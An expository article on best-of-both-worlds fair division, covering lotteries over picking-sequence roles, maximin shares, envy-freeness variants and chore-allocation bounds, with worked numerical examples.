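# Fair division with a random first stage: combining fair chances with guaranteed outcomes

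## Why is a fair lottery not enough, and why is a fair outcome not enough?

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who value them differently. Mathematical work on it goes back to the 1940s, and much of the early theory dealt with resources that people can cut as finely as they like, with a cake as the standard example. But a dormitory room, a place on a course or a night shift goes whole to one person, and using money to even up the result is often unacceptable. Institutions can use lotteries in these cases. *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) lists school places, offices, parking spaces, courses and jury duty as things assigned by lot, and notes that without randomness the result is likely to be asymmetric and to look unfair.

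Economists call a lottery ex-ante fair if the chances are fair before the draw, and ex-post fair if every possible result is fair. A best-of-both-worlds procedure is a lottery with a guarantee of each kind. The literature calls the participants agents and the things they divide items. An item is a good if agents want it and a chore if they would rather not have it.

### One good, two goods, eleven goods

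Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, both want a single good that only one of them can have. Giving it to Bob is as fair as any outcome can be here, but Alice can object that her claim was as strong as his and that she never had a chance. A coin toss answers her objection by giving each of them an even chance, though the outcome is just as unequal.

If there is a second good of the same value, a single coin toss for both goods still gives Alice and Bob even chances, but it is plainly a bad idea because they could have had one each. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2022), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, use the one-good and two-good cases to argue for requiring both fair chances and a fair outcome.

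*On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (Babaioff and Grofman, 2026) illustrates both objections with an example of 11 identical goods. A fixed rule that gives Alice 5 and Bob 6 produces a reasonable outcome but always shortchanges Alice. A coin toss for all 11 gives each agent 5.5 goods on average but leaves one with nothing. If the coin decides only who gets 6 and who gets 5, each agent still gets 5.5 on average and is guaranteed at least 5.

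The two lotteries differ only in their spread, which suggests choosing the lottery with the smallest total variance among those with fair averages. Babaioff and Grofman found that this works when all agents have the same valuation, but can fail when valuations differ, even with two agents and two goods. Suppose Alice values good *x* at 90 and good *y* at 10, while Bob values them at 55 and 45. A fair average for each is 50. If each agent must always receive one good, the only lottery that gives both of them this average is an even coin toss for *x*, and the variances add up to 1,625. Suppose instead that Alice gets *x* and Bob gets *y* with probability 10/11, and Bob gets both with probability 1/11. Bob's average is then 50, Alice's is about 82, and the variances add up to about 919. So any lottery that minimises the total variance must sometimes give both goods to one agent, even though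 each agent could always have received one. Choosing a lottery with fair averages and a small spread therefore does not guarantee that every outcome is fair, so a procedure must be designed to guarantee this directly.

The same example shows the problem with a good fixed rule. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) discuss the maximum Nash welfare rule in *Best of Both Worlds*. This popular method chooses the allocation with the largest product of the agents' values. Giving *x* to Alice yields a product of 90 × 45 = 4,050, and giving it to Bob yields 10 × 55 = 550, so Alice gets the good that both prefer. If they face the same choice every month, she gets it every month. Freeman and colleagues add that even in a single round, people may refuse to join a system if they know beforehand that they will do worse than their competitors.

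### Allocations, lotteries and expected values

An allocation divides all the items into bundles, one for each agent, and some bundles may be empty. Almost all the theory assumes additive valuations, meaning that an agent assigns a number to each item and values a bundle at the sum of its items' numbers. This leaves out items that are worth more together, such as a left and a right shoe, and items that duplicate each other.

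A randomised allocation is a list of allocations with probabilities that sum to 1. An agent who receives bundle B₁ with probability p₁, bundle B₂ with probability p₂ and so on has the expected value p₁v(B₁) + p₂v(B₂) + …, where v is her valuation. Judging a lottery by its expected value means assuming that agents are risk neutral, so that an even chance of 11 goods is worth as much as 5.5 goods for certain. Few people facing a single draw would value the two equally, which is one more reason to want a guarantee on the outcome.

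With additive valuations, an agent's expected value depends only on their probability of getting each item. We can therefore summarise a lottery in a table of these probabilities, with a row for each agent and a column for each item. If we read each probability as a fraction of the item, the table is a fractional allocation. A lottery has a property ex-ante if its fractional allocation has it, and ex-post if every allocation the lottery can produce has it.

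Many lotteries can have the same table of probabilities. Aziz (2020), in *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, gives the example of two agents who both rank three items in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. A coin toss for all three items gives each agent each item with probability one half, and so does a coin toss that gives one agent *a* and the other *b* and *c*. The two lotteries are identical ex-ante, but the second is much fairer ex-post.

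### What counts as a fair share

Some fairness tests compare an agent's bundle with a share calculated from her own valuation, while others compare it with what another agent received. Suppose Alice and Bob divide four goods that Alice values at 7, 5, 4 and 1, for a total of 17.

Her *proportional share* is her value for all the items divided by the number of agents, here 8.5. An allocation is proportional if every agent gets at least her own proportional share. This can be impossible with indivisible goods, as in the single-good example, so *proportionality up to one item* (Prop1) requires only that each agent would have at least her proportional share if some one item from outside her bundle were added to it.

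An agent's *maximin share* (MMS) is the most she can secure by splitting the items into as many bundles as there are agents and then receiving the worst one. Alice's best split puts 7 and 1 in one bundle and 5 and 4 in the other, so her MMS is 8. The worst bundle in a split cannot be worth more than the average bundle, so for goods the MMS never exceeds the proportional share. With the 11 identical goods, the MMS is 5 and the proportional share is 5.5. With the single good, both agents have an MMS of zero, so an outcome that gives Alice nothing still meets hers. For chores, the MMS is the smallest cost an agent can secure when she receives the most costly bundle of her own split. With three equal chores and two agents, the MMS is two chores and the proportional share is one and a half.

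An allocation is *envy-free* (EF) if no agent values another's bundle above her own. This implies proportionality, since a bundle at least as good as each of the others is at least as good as the average. *Envy-freeness up to one item* (EF1) allows envy that would disappear if one item, chosen freely, were removed from the envied bundle. *Envy-freeness up to any item* (EFX) is stricter because the envy must disappear whichever item is removed, even the least valuable. The outcomes below show how much these tests differ.

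| Alice receives | Worth to her | Bob's bundle, worth to her | Tests met on Alice's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 9 | 8 | EF, and so proportional |
| 7 and 1 | 8 | 9 | EFX and full MMS, but not proportional |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | EF1 but not EFX; 7/8 of her MMS |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | Prop1 but not EF1; half of her MMS |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | None of these tests |

In the third row, removing the good worth 5 from Bob's bundle reduces its value to Alice to 5, below the 7 she assigns her own. Removing the good worth 1 instead leaves a bundle she values at 9, so EFX fails. In the fourth row, Alice values Bob's bundle at 6 even without his best good, and her own at 4. Adding that good to her own bundle would raise its value to 11, which is above 8.5. An allocation passes a test only if it passes for every agent.

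### How much any single outcome can promise

Each outcome of a lottery is an ordinary allocation, so a lottery can guarantee a fairness property ex-post only if some allocation has that property. An EF1 allocation always exists, and agents can reach one by taking turns to pick. But Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, constructed a case with three agents and eight goods that has no EFX allocation, using valuations with diminishing returns. With additive valuations, an EFX allocation always exists for three agents. For four or more the question is open, although *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) records that one always exists for four agents and at most nine goods.

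Two agents can always both get their MMS. Alice splits the items into two bundles that each meet her MMS, and Bob takes the one he prefers, which is worth at least half of the total to him and therefore at least his MMS. With three or more agents, each can still find a split in which every bundle meets her MMS, but different agents may need different splits, and sometimes no allocation satisfies everyone. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) credits Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang with the first such examples.

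Researchers therefore ask what fraction of the MMS every agent can have at once. An allocation that gives each agent at least 7/9 of her MMS always exists, and for three agents a fraction of 11/12 is known to be achievable. Ezra and Garbuz built a case with four agents and eleven goods in which every allocation leaves somebody with at most 20/21 of her MMS. Feige and Grinberg (2026) proved in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* that any fraction below 1 is achievable once there are enough agents. For chores, some allocation always keeps each agent's cost to at most 13/11 of her MMS, and Ezra and Garbuz showed that no factor below 31/30 works in every case.

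None of these results requires the chances to be fair before the draw. A best-of-both-worlds procedure does, and the question is how much of such a guarantee is still possible under that requirement.

### Where the idea came from

The groundwork comes from the economics of random assignment, where each person receives exactly one position or object, such as a place in a dormitory. In *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) found a flaw in the obvious method of drawing people in random order and letting each choose. Suppose two people each value positions A, B and C at 100, 10 and 0, and a third values them at 100, 80 and 0. All three rank the positions alike, so a random order gives each person a one-third chance of each position, and their expected values are 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. If the third person took B and the other two tossed a coin for A, with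 the loser getting C, the expected values would be 50, 50 and 80. Everyone's expected value would rise, even though no outcome of the random order looked wasteful once it had happened.

Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed allocating probabilities directly. Each person gets a budget of artificial money and buys chances of positions at market-clearing prices, and a lottery turns those chances into assignments. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001) replaced the market with a simpler "eating" procedure, in which people consume probability shares of their favourite remaining objects at equal speed.

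When each person receives one object, every outcome is trivially EF1, since removing one object empties any bundle. EF1 becomes a constraint once people receive several objects. Budish and colleagues extended the earlier methods to that setting and noticed a problem when two agents rank four objects the same way. A lottery can give each agent an even chance of every object, yet always give the best two to one agent or the other. They addressed this by adding an artificial constraint, that each agent receives exactly one of the best two, before turning the probabilities into a lottery.

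Aziz (2020) posed the problem in general terms in *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, calling it an "interesting challenge" to realise a fair set of chances through outcomes that themselves satisfy some weaker form of fairness. Freeman and colleagues studied the problem for indivisible goods and named the approach "best of both worlds". They proved that with additive valuations there is always a lottery that is envy-free ex-ante and EF1 ex-post. Aziz soon reached the same guarantees by a simpler route, and the four researchers merged their work in a journal article, also called *Best of Both Worlds*.

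### Two ways to build such a lottery

One design assigns roles to agents at random and then runs a fixed procedure. A role might be a set of turns in a picking sequence. Whatever the procedure guarantees to every role holds in every outcome, so it remains to check whether each agent's average over the roles is fair. When all agents have the same valuation, it is enough to split the items into the bundles that define the MMS and hand those bundles out at random. Agents with different valuations may disagree about which role is best and how much it is worth, so the fairness of the averages then needs a proof.

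The other design starts from a fractional allocation with the desired chances and randomly rounds it into whole items. The fractional allocation is already fair ex ante, so the difficulty is in the rounding. The basic tool is the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which applies to tables with as many agents as items in which every row and column sums to 1. Any such table is a weighted average of assignments that give each agent one whole item, and the weights serve as the lottery's probabilities. Extensions of the theorem to larger bundles yield what Babaioff and colleagues call a faithful implementation, a lottery that preserves every agent's expected value and keeps the value each agent actually receives within one item's value of that expected value.

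The division of the 11 identical goods fits either description. A coin flip can decide whether Alice or Bob gets the role with six picks, and the other gets the role with five. Or one can write one half in every cell of the table, which gives each agent an average of 5.5 goods, and then round one agent's total up to 6 and the other's down to 5.

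## What does drawing picking roles at random guarantee, and why?

Drawing picking roles uniformly at random gives every agent at least her proportional share in expectation, measured by her own valuation. This holds even when agents value the goods differently and what an agent gets from a role depends on what the others take first. With the 11 identical goods, a coin toss between the roles was obviously fair because both agents agreed on what each role was worth.

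### Picking sequences

In *On picking sequences for chores*, Feige and Huang (2022) separate the picking sequence from the agents who use it. The designer first writes a list of roles with one entry per item. For example, the list 123321 divides six items among three roles: role 1 picks first and last, role 2 picks second and fifth, and role 3 picks third and fourth. Then, before picking begins, a preliminary stage matches agents one to one with roles. In each round, the agent who holds the listed role takes one of the remaining items.

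To write the list, the designer needs to know the number of agents, the number of items and each agent's entitlement, but not the agents' valuations. The agents never have to assign numerical values to the items, since they only choose an item when their turn comes. Feige and Huang count this among the method's attractions, along with its transparency, meaning that an agent can see exactly how she got her bundle.

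The best-known sequence is *round robin*, which repeats the same order in every round (123123…). *Balanced alternation*, or the snake, reverses the order every other round (123321123321…). Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025), in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences*, call a sequence recursively balanced if no role is ever more than one turn ahead of another. Round robin and the snake qualify, but 112233 does not, because role 1 gets two turns before role 2 gets any.

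An agent picks greedily if she takes her favourite remaining good (or the least costly remaining chore) at every turn. Feige and Huang point out that this is the best policy for an agent who wants to make her worst possible bundle as good as possible. In the worst case, the others share her ranking and always take the best item left. Against such opponents, no other policy would get her more of her top *k* goods, for any *k*. An agent who knows what the others want can sometimes do better by leaving until later an item that nobody else will take before then, but this relies on her information being right.

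### Three ways to match agents with roles

Feige and Huang distinguish three kinds of preliminary stage. In the *adversarial* kind, used mainly in proofs, an imagined opponent chooses the matching from all those the entitlements allow. Whatever an agent is sure to receive even in the worst such matching is an ex-post guarantee.

An *oblivious* preliminary stage draws the matching of agents with roles from a fixed probability distribution, ignoring the agents' valuations. It is meant to add ex-ante guarantees to a sequence that already has good ex-post ones. When agents have equal entitlements, the draw is usually uniform, so every matching is equally likely. An Israeli housing programme uses such a draw, with small adjustments, to decide the order in which eligible households choose their homes.

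In a *strategic* preliminary stage, agents' valuations can affect how the roles are allocated. Feige and Huang let agents choose their roles in random order, which can improve on the expected values from a uniform draw.

### Why a uniform draw gives the proportional share

Suppose *n* agents with equal entitlements divide *m* goods. One of them, Alice, has an additive valuation *v* and always picks the remaining good she values most. Let g₁, …, g_m be the goods in order from her most to least valued.

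1. When round *r* begins, the agents have taken *r* − 1 goods. Even if all of these were among Alice's *r* favourites, one of the *r* is still there. If the turn in round *r* is hers, she therefore gets a good worth at least v(g_r).
2. Each role has its own set of rounds. Since Alice's valuation is additive, her bundle in a given role is worth at least the sum of v(g_r) over that role's rounds. Call this sum the role's floor.
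3. Every round belongs to exactly one role. Adding up the floors of all *n* roles therefore counts each good once, and the total is v(g₁) + … + v(g_m), Alice's value for everything.
4. A uniform draw gives Alice each role with probability 1/*n*. Her expected value is at least the average of the floors, which is her value for everything divided by *n*. This is her proportional share.

Step 1 holds whatever valuations the other agents have and however carelessly they pick. It holds even if they know Alice's ranking and conspire against her after seeing the result of the draw, because each floor holds separately for its role. The argument also doesn't depend on the order of the roles in the list. Freeman and colleagues had already shown that round robin with a random order is ex-ante proportional, and Feige and Huang's version covers every picking sequence.

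Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol divide six goods that Alice values at 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The total is 36, so her proportional share is 12. Her MMS is 11, from the bundles {10, 3}, {8, 4} and {6, 5}. In the order 123123, role 1 picks in rounds 1 and 4, so its floor is the value of her first and fourth favourites, 10 + 5 = 15. The other floors are calculated the same way. The last row of the table is for a list in which role 1 takes everything.

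| Order | Floor in role 1 | Floor in role 2 | Floor in role 3 | Mean | Lowest floor as a share of her MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123123 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 9/11 |
| 123321 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| 111111 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The mean of the floors is 12 in all three lines, as step 3 requires. The designer's choice of sequence affects only how far the floors spread around that mean. The last line is the crude lottery that gives everything to one agent, and it has the same ex-ante guarantee as the other two.

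Alice gets exactly the floor of her role if Bob and Carol rank the goods as she does and also pick greedily. Feige and Huang prove that this is always the worst case for a greedy picker. She can do better when their tastes differ. For example, if Bob and Carol both rank the six goods in the opposite order, Alice gets her two favourites, worth 18, in any role under either 123123 or 123321.

The first step also shows that, for every *k*, Alice can expect at least *k*/*n* goods from among her *k* favourites. Any good she picks in the first *k* rounds must be one of her *k* favourites, and she gets *k*/*n* picks in those rounds on average over the roles. In the example, she can expect at least a third of a good from her top one and two thirds from her top two. This is stronger than a guarantee about expected value, because it depends only on her ranking and implies the proportional share for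 any additive valuation that fits the ranking. Alice can therefore rely on it without working out how much more she likes one good than another.

The draw doesn't have to cover all *n*! matchings, because step 4 uses only the fact that each agent has each role with probability 1/*n*. With three agents, a draw among three matchings is enough: Alice, Bob and Carol in roles 1, 2 and 3; in roles 2, 3 and 1; or in roles 3, 1 and 2. A group that divides the same goods every month could use these matchings in turn instead of holding a lottery. Over every three months, each agent who picks greedily would receive at least three times her proportional share of one month's goods.

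For chores, the inequalities are reversed. At the start of round *r*, at most *r* − 1 of an agent's *r* cheapest chores are gone, so a greedy picker takes one that costs no more than her *r*-th cheapest. Her expected cost over the random draw of roles is therefore at most her proportional share. If the six numbers above are costs, her MMS is 13, because some bundle must contain the chore that costs 10, and the best split has bundles costing 13, 12 and 11. Her cost is at most 9, 12 or 15 under 123123, depending on her role, and at most 13, 12 or 11 under 123321. These bounds average 12 for both orders, but only the second order guarantees her a cost no higher than her MMS in every role.

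The same counting is useful for allocations that did not come from a picking sequence. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Best-of-Many-Worlds MMS Allocation for Chores with Sublinear Disposals*, use it to reduce any chore problem to one in which all agents rank the chores alike. They first solve this simpler problem, which assigns each agent certain ranks, such as "third most costly", rather than actual chores. Then, from the least costly rank to the most costly, the agent who holds each rank takes the remaining chore that costs her least. When they reach rank *t*, at least *t* chores remain, and at most *t* − 1 of them can cost her more than her own *t*-th most costly chore, so the one she takes costs her no more than that. Each agent's total cost is therefore no higher than in the simpler problem, and any limit on it there still holds.

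### What the argument assumes

Step 2 fails without additive valuations. Suppose two agents each value a pair of shoes at 100 and a single shoe at 0. Under the order 12, each agent gets one shoe, worth 0, whichever role they draw, although half the value of the pair is 50. The crude lottery does better because it gives each agent an even chance of getting both shoes, which is worth 50 in expectation.

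The guarantee also covers only agents who pick greedily. Suppose Alice holds role 1 under 123123 and takes the good worth 8 first, hoping the one worth 10 will still be there in round 4. If Bob and Carol take the goods worth 10 and 6, she finishes with 8 + 5 = 13 when she could have been sure of 15. Bob's and Carol's guarantees hold whatever she does.

Step 4 relies on equal entitlements because it gives every agent the same chance of each role. If Alice were entitled to half of the six goods, her fair expectation would be 18, but a uniform draw among these roles would still guarantee her only 12. With unequal entitlements, the sequence, the draw, or both would have to change.

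The proportional share is also guaranteed only before the draw. Once Alice knows that she has role 3 under 123123, she is guaranteed only 9. If agents could withdraw after seeing their roles, those with bad roles might leave, so the group has to commit beforehand. A risk-averse agent would prefer 123321 here, because its floors are closer together.

The proportional share is a minimum, and other lotteries may give everyone more. Feige and Huang recall that when each agent receives one item, the eating procedure of Bogomolnaia and Moulin can give agents better chances than any lottery over picking orders. Proportionality in expectation is also weaker than envy-freeness in expectation. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) presents a random order as the remedy for early pickers' advantage in round robin, but notes that an agent can still prefer another agent's chances to her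 own.

### Why the draw costs nothing afterwards

If a limit holds for every role, it holds whichever roles the draw assigns. In Feige and Huang's terms, anything proved about a picking sequence under an adversarial preliminary stage also holds under an oblivious one.

Round robin produces an allocation that is EF1 for every role. Alice and Bob can stand for any two roles. If Alice picks before Bob in each round, she prefers each of her picks to the one he makes after it, so she does not envy him. If Bob picks first, she does not envy what is left of his bundle once the good he took in round 1 is removed, because her first pick came before his second, her second before his third, and so on. Together with the averaging argument, this shows that round robin in random order is proportional ex-ante and EF1 ex-post, as Freeman and colleagues recorded.

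Celine and colleagues showed that only recursively balanced sequences always produce EF1 allocations. If some role is ever two turns ahead of another, suppose that the two agents who hold these roles value every good taken by then at 1 and the rest at 0. The agent who is behind has at least two fewer valuable goods, so she still envies the other agent after one good is removed from his bundle. With the six goods of the example, the order 112233 gives role 3 a floor of 4 + 3 = 7. If everyone shares Alice's ranking and she holds role 3, the agent in role 1 gets the goods she values at 10 and 8. She would envy him even without the good worth 10, because 8 is more than 7. The average floor is again 12, so a uniform draw of roles makes this sequence ex-ante proportional too, but the draw cannot make the sequence EF1.

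Because the average floor is the same for every sequence, a designer who wants ex-ante proportionality can choose the sequence purely for its ex-post properties. For goods, Celine and colleagues found which recursively balanced sequences have the best worst-case MMS guarantee. Round robin is among the worst. With three agents and goods worth 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, an agent's MMS is 3, since she can bundle the three goods worth 1 together. In role 3 under round robin (123123), she may get only her third and sixth favourites, which are worth 1 in total, a third of her MMS. Under 123321 with six goods, an agent gets at least half of her MMS in every role.

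The snake loses this advantage as the number of goods grows, because role 3 picks last again in the third round. Celine and colleagues proved that with three agents and eight or more goods, the snake's guarantee is also only a third. The best sequences include those that let the last picker of the first round go first in every later round, as in 123 321 321. But with *n* agents and 2*n* goods, the best guarantee of any recursively balanced sequence is only 2/(*n* + 1) of the MMS, or about 2% for 100 agents. Feige and Huang note that no picking sequence of any kind guarantees a constant fraction of the MMS for goods.

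Which of two balanced sequences is better for the worst-off agent depends on the agents' valuations. Celine and colleagues found that when all agents have the same valuation, round robin leaves the worst-off agent with no more than any other recursively balanced sequence does. But in their example of two agents who rank four goods alike but value them by different amounts, the worse-off agent gets 9 under round robin (1212) and 8 under 1221.

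Picking sequences do much better with chores, where they can keep each agent's cost within a constant multiple of her MMS no matter how many agents there are. Aziz, Li and Wu had designed a sequence that kept every agent's cost to at most 5/3 of her MMS. Babaioff and colleagues observed that adding a random matching to this sequence produced a lottery that kept the same limit and was also proportional ex-ante. Feige and Huang later designed sequences with a limit of 8/5, and Lin and colleagues have since reached 4/3 with a lottery that is not based on picking.

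### Fair procedures and the choice of sequence

Feige and Huang also consider *procedural fairness*, which concerns how the procedure treats agents rather than what they receive or can expect to receive. They find it hard to define formally and give an informal version. The procedure should treat agents with equal entitlements identically, and treat agents more favourably if they have a higher entitlement to goods or a lower responsibility for chores. Drawing roles uniformly at random is one way to meet this standard when entitlements are equal. Always giving Alice role 1 fails it, even under 123321, where the roles differ little.

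Equal treatment is a weak requirement on its own. Even a list that gives everything to role 1 meets it after a uniform draw, since every agent has the same chance of getting that role. Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee equal expected values. Chernulich and Yenmez (2026) point out in *Who Picks First?* that in a draft with a random order, everyone has the same chance of each position, but their expected welfare can differ because their preferences do. For example, someone who likes what nobody else wants will usually do well in any position.

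Chernulich and Yenmez study which picking sequences are fair when the goods do not divide evenly and some agents must get one more than others. They consider the objection that a fair lottery already treats everyone alike, so nobody is owed anything after the draw. They reply that members of a group see and compare the bundles they receive, not their chances. The averaging argument supports their concern with the sequence, because the uniform draw guarantees the same minimum expected value for every sequence and so gives no reason to prefer one to another.

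In their main example, three fans share tickets to seven games and rank the games in the same order. A lottery puts the fans in the order A, B, C. Suppose the best ticket is worth 7 points, the next 6, and so on down to 1.

| Rule | Picking order | A's points | B's points | C's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | ABC ABC A | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Snake | ABC CBA A | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Block-snake | ABC BAC C | 10 | 10 | 8 |

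Round robin and the snake give the extra ticket to A, who also has the first pick. In the block-snake order, which Chernulich and Yenmez favour, the fans with fewer tickets pick first in every round, and their order reverses from one round to the next. Early picks compensate A and B for having one ticket fewer than C. All three rules are EF1, but only the block-snake also ensures that a fan with fewer tickets never envies a larger bundle once one ticket is removed from it, whichever ticket that is. This holds for every additive valuation that fits the fans' rankings. The snake fails this test if the best game is worth far more than the rest, because A gets both that game and the extra ticket.

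Because the guarantee doesn't depend on how much each ticket is worth, it can overcompensate fans who get fewer tickets. In the table, C has the most tickets and the fewest points. Chernulich and Yenmez give a starker example with two fans, nineteen games and values that fall in equal steps from 19 to 1. The block-snake gives 99 points to the fan with nine tickets and 91 to the fan with ten, whereas a snake that starts with the nine-ticket fan gives each of them 95. Chernulich and Yenmez accept the imbalance because neither fan had a claim to the extra ticket. Before the draw, each fan can expect 95 points under either order.

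## How small can the loss after the draw be made?

A uniform draw fixes an agent's average over the roles, but the designer still controls how bad the worst role is. When agents with equal entitlements divide chores, a well-chosen picking sequence keeps every role's cost to at most 8/5 of the agent's MMS, and small groups can achieve a lower ratio. For goods, the fraction of the MMS that a picking sequence can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

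### Reading a sequence from the costliest chore down

Feige and Huang show that, for both goods and chores, a greedy picker does worst when all agents rank the items alike and pick greedily. With chores, the least burdensome ones then go first, so at each of her turns the remaining chores are the ones she finds most burdensome.

We can therefore find a sequence's worst case by assuming that everyone ranks the chores the same way. The sequence then determines who gets each chore. With *m* chores, whoever picks in round *r* gets the (*m* − *r* + 1)-th worst. Designing this allocation is easier if we start with the worst chore, so the orders below run from the worst chore to the least bad. Reversing an order gives the picking sequence.

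Suppose three agents divide seven chores whose costs are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2 for every agent. The total is 24, so the proportional share is 8. The MMS is also 8, because the chores can be split into the bundles {6, 2}, {5, 3} and {4, 2, 2}.

| Order, costliest chore first | Role 1 pays | Role 2 pays | Role 3 pays | Highest cost / MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1321321 (round robin) | 11 | 6 | 7 | 11/8 |
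| 1233212 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9/8 |
| 1232133 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The mean is 8 in every line, as the averaging argument requires. Role 1 does badly under round robin because it picks both first and last, and the last pick is the chore that costs 6.

The designer has to choose an order without knowing the costs, so the relevant measure is an order's worst ratio over all the costs that the agents might have. The third order looks ideal, but if the costs were 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the MMS would be 2 and role 2 would have a total cost of 3 under 1232133, while every role would have a total cost of 2 under 1233212.

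### From round robin to 5/3

An agent's MMS for chores is at least her proportional share, and at least the cost of her costliest chore, since some bundle must contain that chore. These two bounds are enough to show that round robin keeps every agent's cost to at most 2 − 1/*n* times her MMS. *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Li and Wu, 2020) starts from this result.

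Suppose an agent draws the role that gets the costliest chore, and this chore costs *f* times her MMS, where *f* is at most 1. After that, she takes the cheapest of every *n* consecutive chores, so the rest of her bundle costs at most 1/*n* of the total cost of the other chores. All the chores together cost at most *n* times her MMS, so her bundle costs at most *f* + (*n* − *f*)/*n* times her MMS. This bound is largest when *f* = 1, where it equals 2 − 1/*n*.

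The bound is exact. Suppose three agents divide one chore with disutility 3 and six with disutility 1, so the MMS is 3. Under round robin, the agent with the large chore also takes two of the six small ones, even though the large chore alone already equals her MMS. Her total disutility is 5, which is 5/3 of her MMS.

Aziz, Li and Wu corrected this with an order called *Sesqui-Round Robin*. It gives one chore to each role from 1 to *n*, then a second chore to each role in the upper half, in reverse, and repeats. For three agents the pattern is 12332, and for four it is 123443. A role in the lower half now takes only about one in every 1.5*n* chores. The chores after its first add at most two thirds of the MMS, so its total is at most 5/3 of the MMS. Roles in the upper half take chores twice as often, but their first chore is less burdensome relative to the others. Aziz and colleagues proved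 that the 5/3 bound holds for these roles too.

For two agents, the pattern 122 gives a ratio of 4/3. Role 2 gets the two least burdensome of every three chores, so its burden is at most two thirds of the total, and the total is at most twice the MMS. Role 1 gets the most burdensome chore, with burden *f*, and then the least burdensome of every three that follow. With the MMS scaled to 1, role 1's burden is at most *f* + (2 − *f*)/3, which is largest at *f* = 1, where it equals 4/3.

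No order can do better for two agents. Suppose there are four chores. If the role with the costliest chore gets nothing else, the other role gets three chores. When each chore costs 1, the agent in that other role bears a cost of 3, while her MMS is 2. If the role with the costliest chore gets a second one, the agent in that role might have costs of 3, 1, 1 and 1 for the four chores. She then bears a cost of at least 4, while her MMS is 3.

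The same argument rules out every other method that uses only the agents' rankings. When the rankings are identical, such a method must allocate the sorted chores without regard to their costs. That allocation is equivalent to a picking sequence, and agents who pick greedily do no worse under that sequence when their rankings differ. So a picking sequence can match the worst-case ratio of any method based on rankings alone. Randomising does not improve the ex-post guarantee, because the same argument applies to every outcome of the lottery.

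### The chore share and the ridge

Computing an agent's MMS is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and its value is awkward to handle in proofs. Feige and Huang replaced it with a simpler number, the *chore share*. With equal entitlements, it is the largest of three quantities:

- the proportional share;
- the cost of the costliest chore;
- the combined cost of the *n*-th and (*n* + 1)-th costliest chores.

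The MMS is at least as large as each of these. This holds for the last one because the *n* + 1 costliest chores go into *n* bundles, so some bundle contains two of them. In the seven-chore example, the three quantities are 8, 6 and 4 + 3 = 7, so the chore share is 8.

The chore share is never higher than the MMS and can be lower. If three agents divide seven chores that each cost 1, the chore share is 7/3, but some bundle must contain at least three chores, so the MMS is 3. A cost limit set at a multiple of the chore share is therefore at least as strict as one set at the same multiple of the MMS.

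Feige and Huang then showed how an order must begin for its ratio to be below 3/2 when there are at least 2*n* chores.

1. No role can get two of the *n* costliest chores. If those chores each cost 1 and the rest cost nothing, the MMS is 1 and that role pays 2.
2. No role can get three of the 2*n* costliest. If those each cost 1/2 and the rest nothing, the MMS is again 1 and that role pays 3/2.
3. If role *i* takes the *i*-th costliest chore, its second chore cannot come before position 2*n* − *i* + 1. Otherwise, let the first *i* chores cost 1 each and the next 2(*n* − *i*) cost 1/2 each. The MMS is 1, and the role pays 3/2.

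Only one beginning satisfies all three conditions, and Feige and Huang call it a *ridge*. In a ridge, the *n* most costly chores go to roles 1 to *n* in order, and the next *n* go to the same roles in reverse. The second order in the table begins with the ridge for three agents, 123321. The third order breaks the last condition because role 2 gets its second chore at position 4 instead of position 5.

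### How much each role can still take

After the ridge, Feige and Huang limit how often each role can take another chore. They fix a target ratio ρ and give each role a *period* *p*, meaning the role may take at most one chore in every *p*. They choose the shortest period that keeps the agent's cost within ρ times her chore share, whatever her costs are.

With the chore share set to 1, the chores cost at most *n* in total. For a role with a low number *i*, the worst case is that the first *i* chores cost 1 each and the remaining *n* − *i* units of cost are spread over many small chores. The role already bears a cost of 1, so its period *p* must satisfy 1 + (*n* − *i*)/*p* = ρ. For a role near the middle, the worst case is that all the chores are small and equal, which gives *n*/*p* = ρ. For a role with a high number, the worst case is that its two ridge chores and every chore before them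 cost 1/2 each. That leaves (*i* − 1)/2 units for the rest, so 1 + (*i* − 1)/(2*p*) = ρ.

A lower ρ makes the periods longer. But every chore has to go to somebody, so the limits must allow the roles together to have taken at least *j* chores by every position *j*. This is the *covering constraint*. In the long run, a role with period *p* can take 1/*p* of the chores, so these fractions must add up to at least 1.

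With three agents and ρ = 7/5, the periods are 5, 5/2 and 5/2. The fractions are 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, which add up to exactly 1, so with a lower ρ the three roles could not cover all the chores. The order 123321 followed by repetitions of 23321 meets every limit, so 7/5 is achievable. This is the same order as Sesqui-Round Robin, and Aziz and colleagues had already proved that no method based on rankings can improve on its ratio.

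For four agents, the fractions add up to 1 at ρ = 10/7, with periods of 7, 14/3, 14/5 and 7/2. But chores can't be split, and this order fails at the eleventh chore. After the ridge 12344321, roles 1 and 2 may not take any of the next three chores, and roles 3 and 4 may take only one each, so no one can take the third. Feige and Huang solved this by shortening role 2's period, which raises the ratio to 13/9. In the worst case, the agent in role 2 has two chores that cost 1 and nine that cost 2/9, and she receives one of the large chores and two of the small ones.

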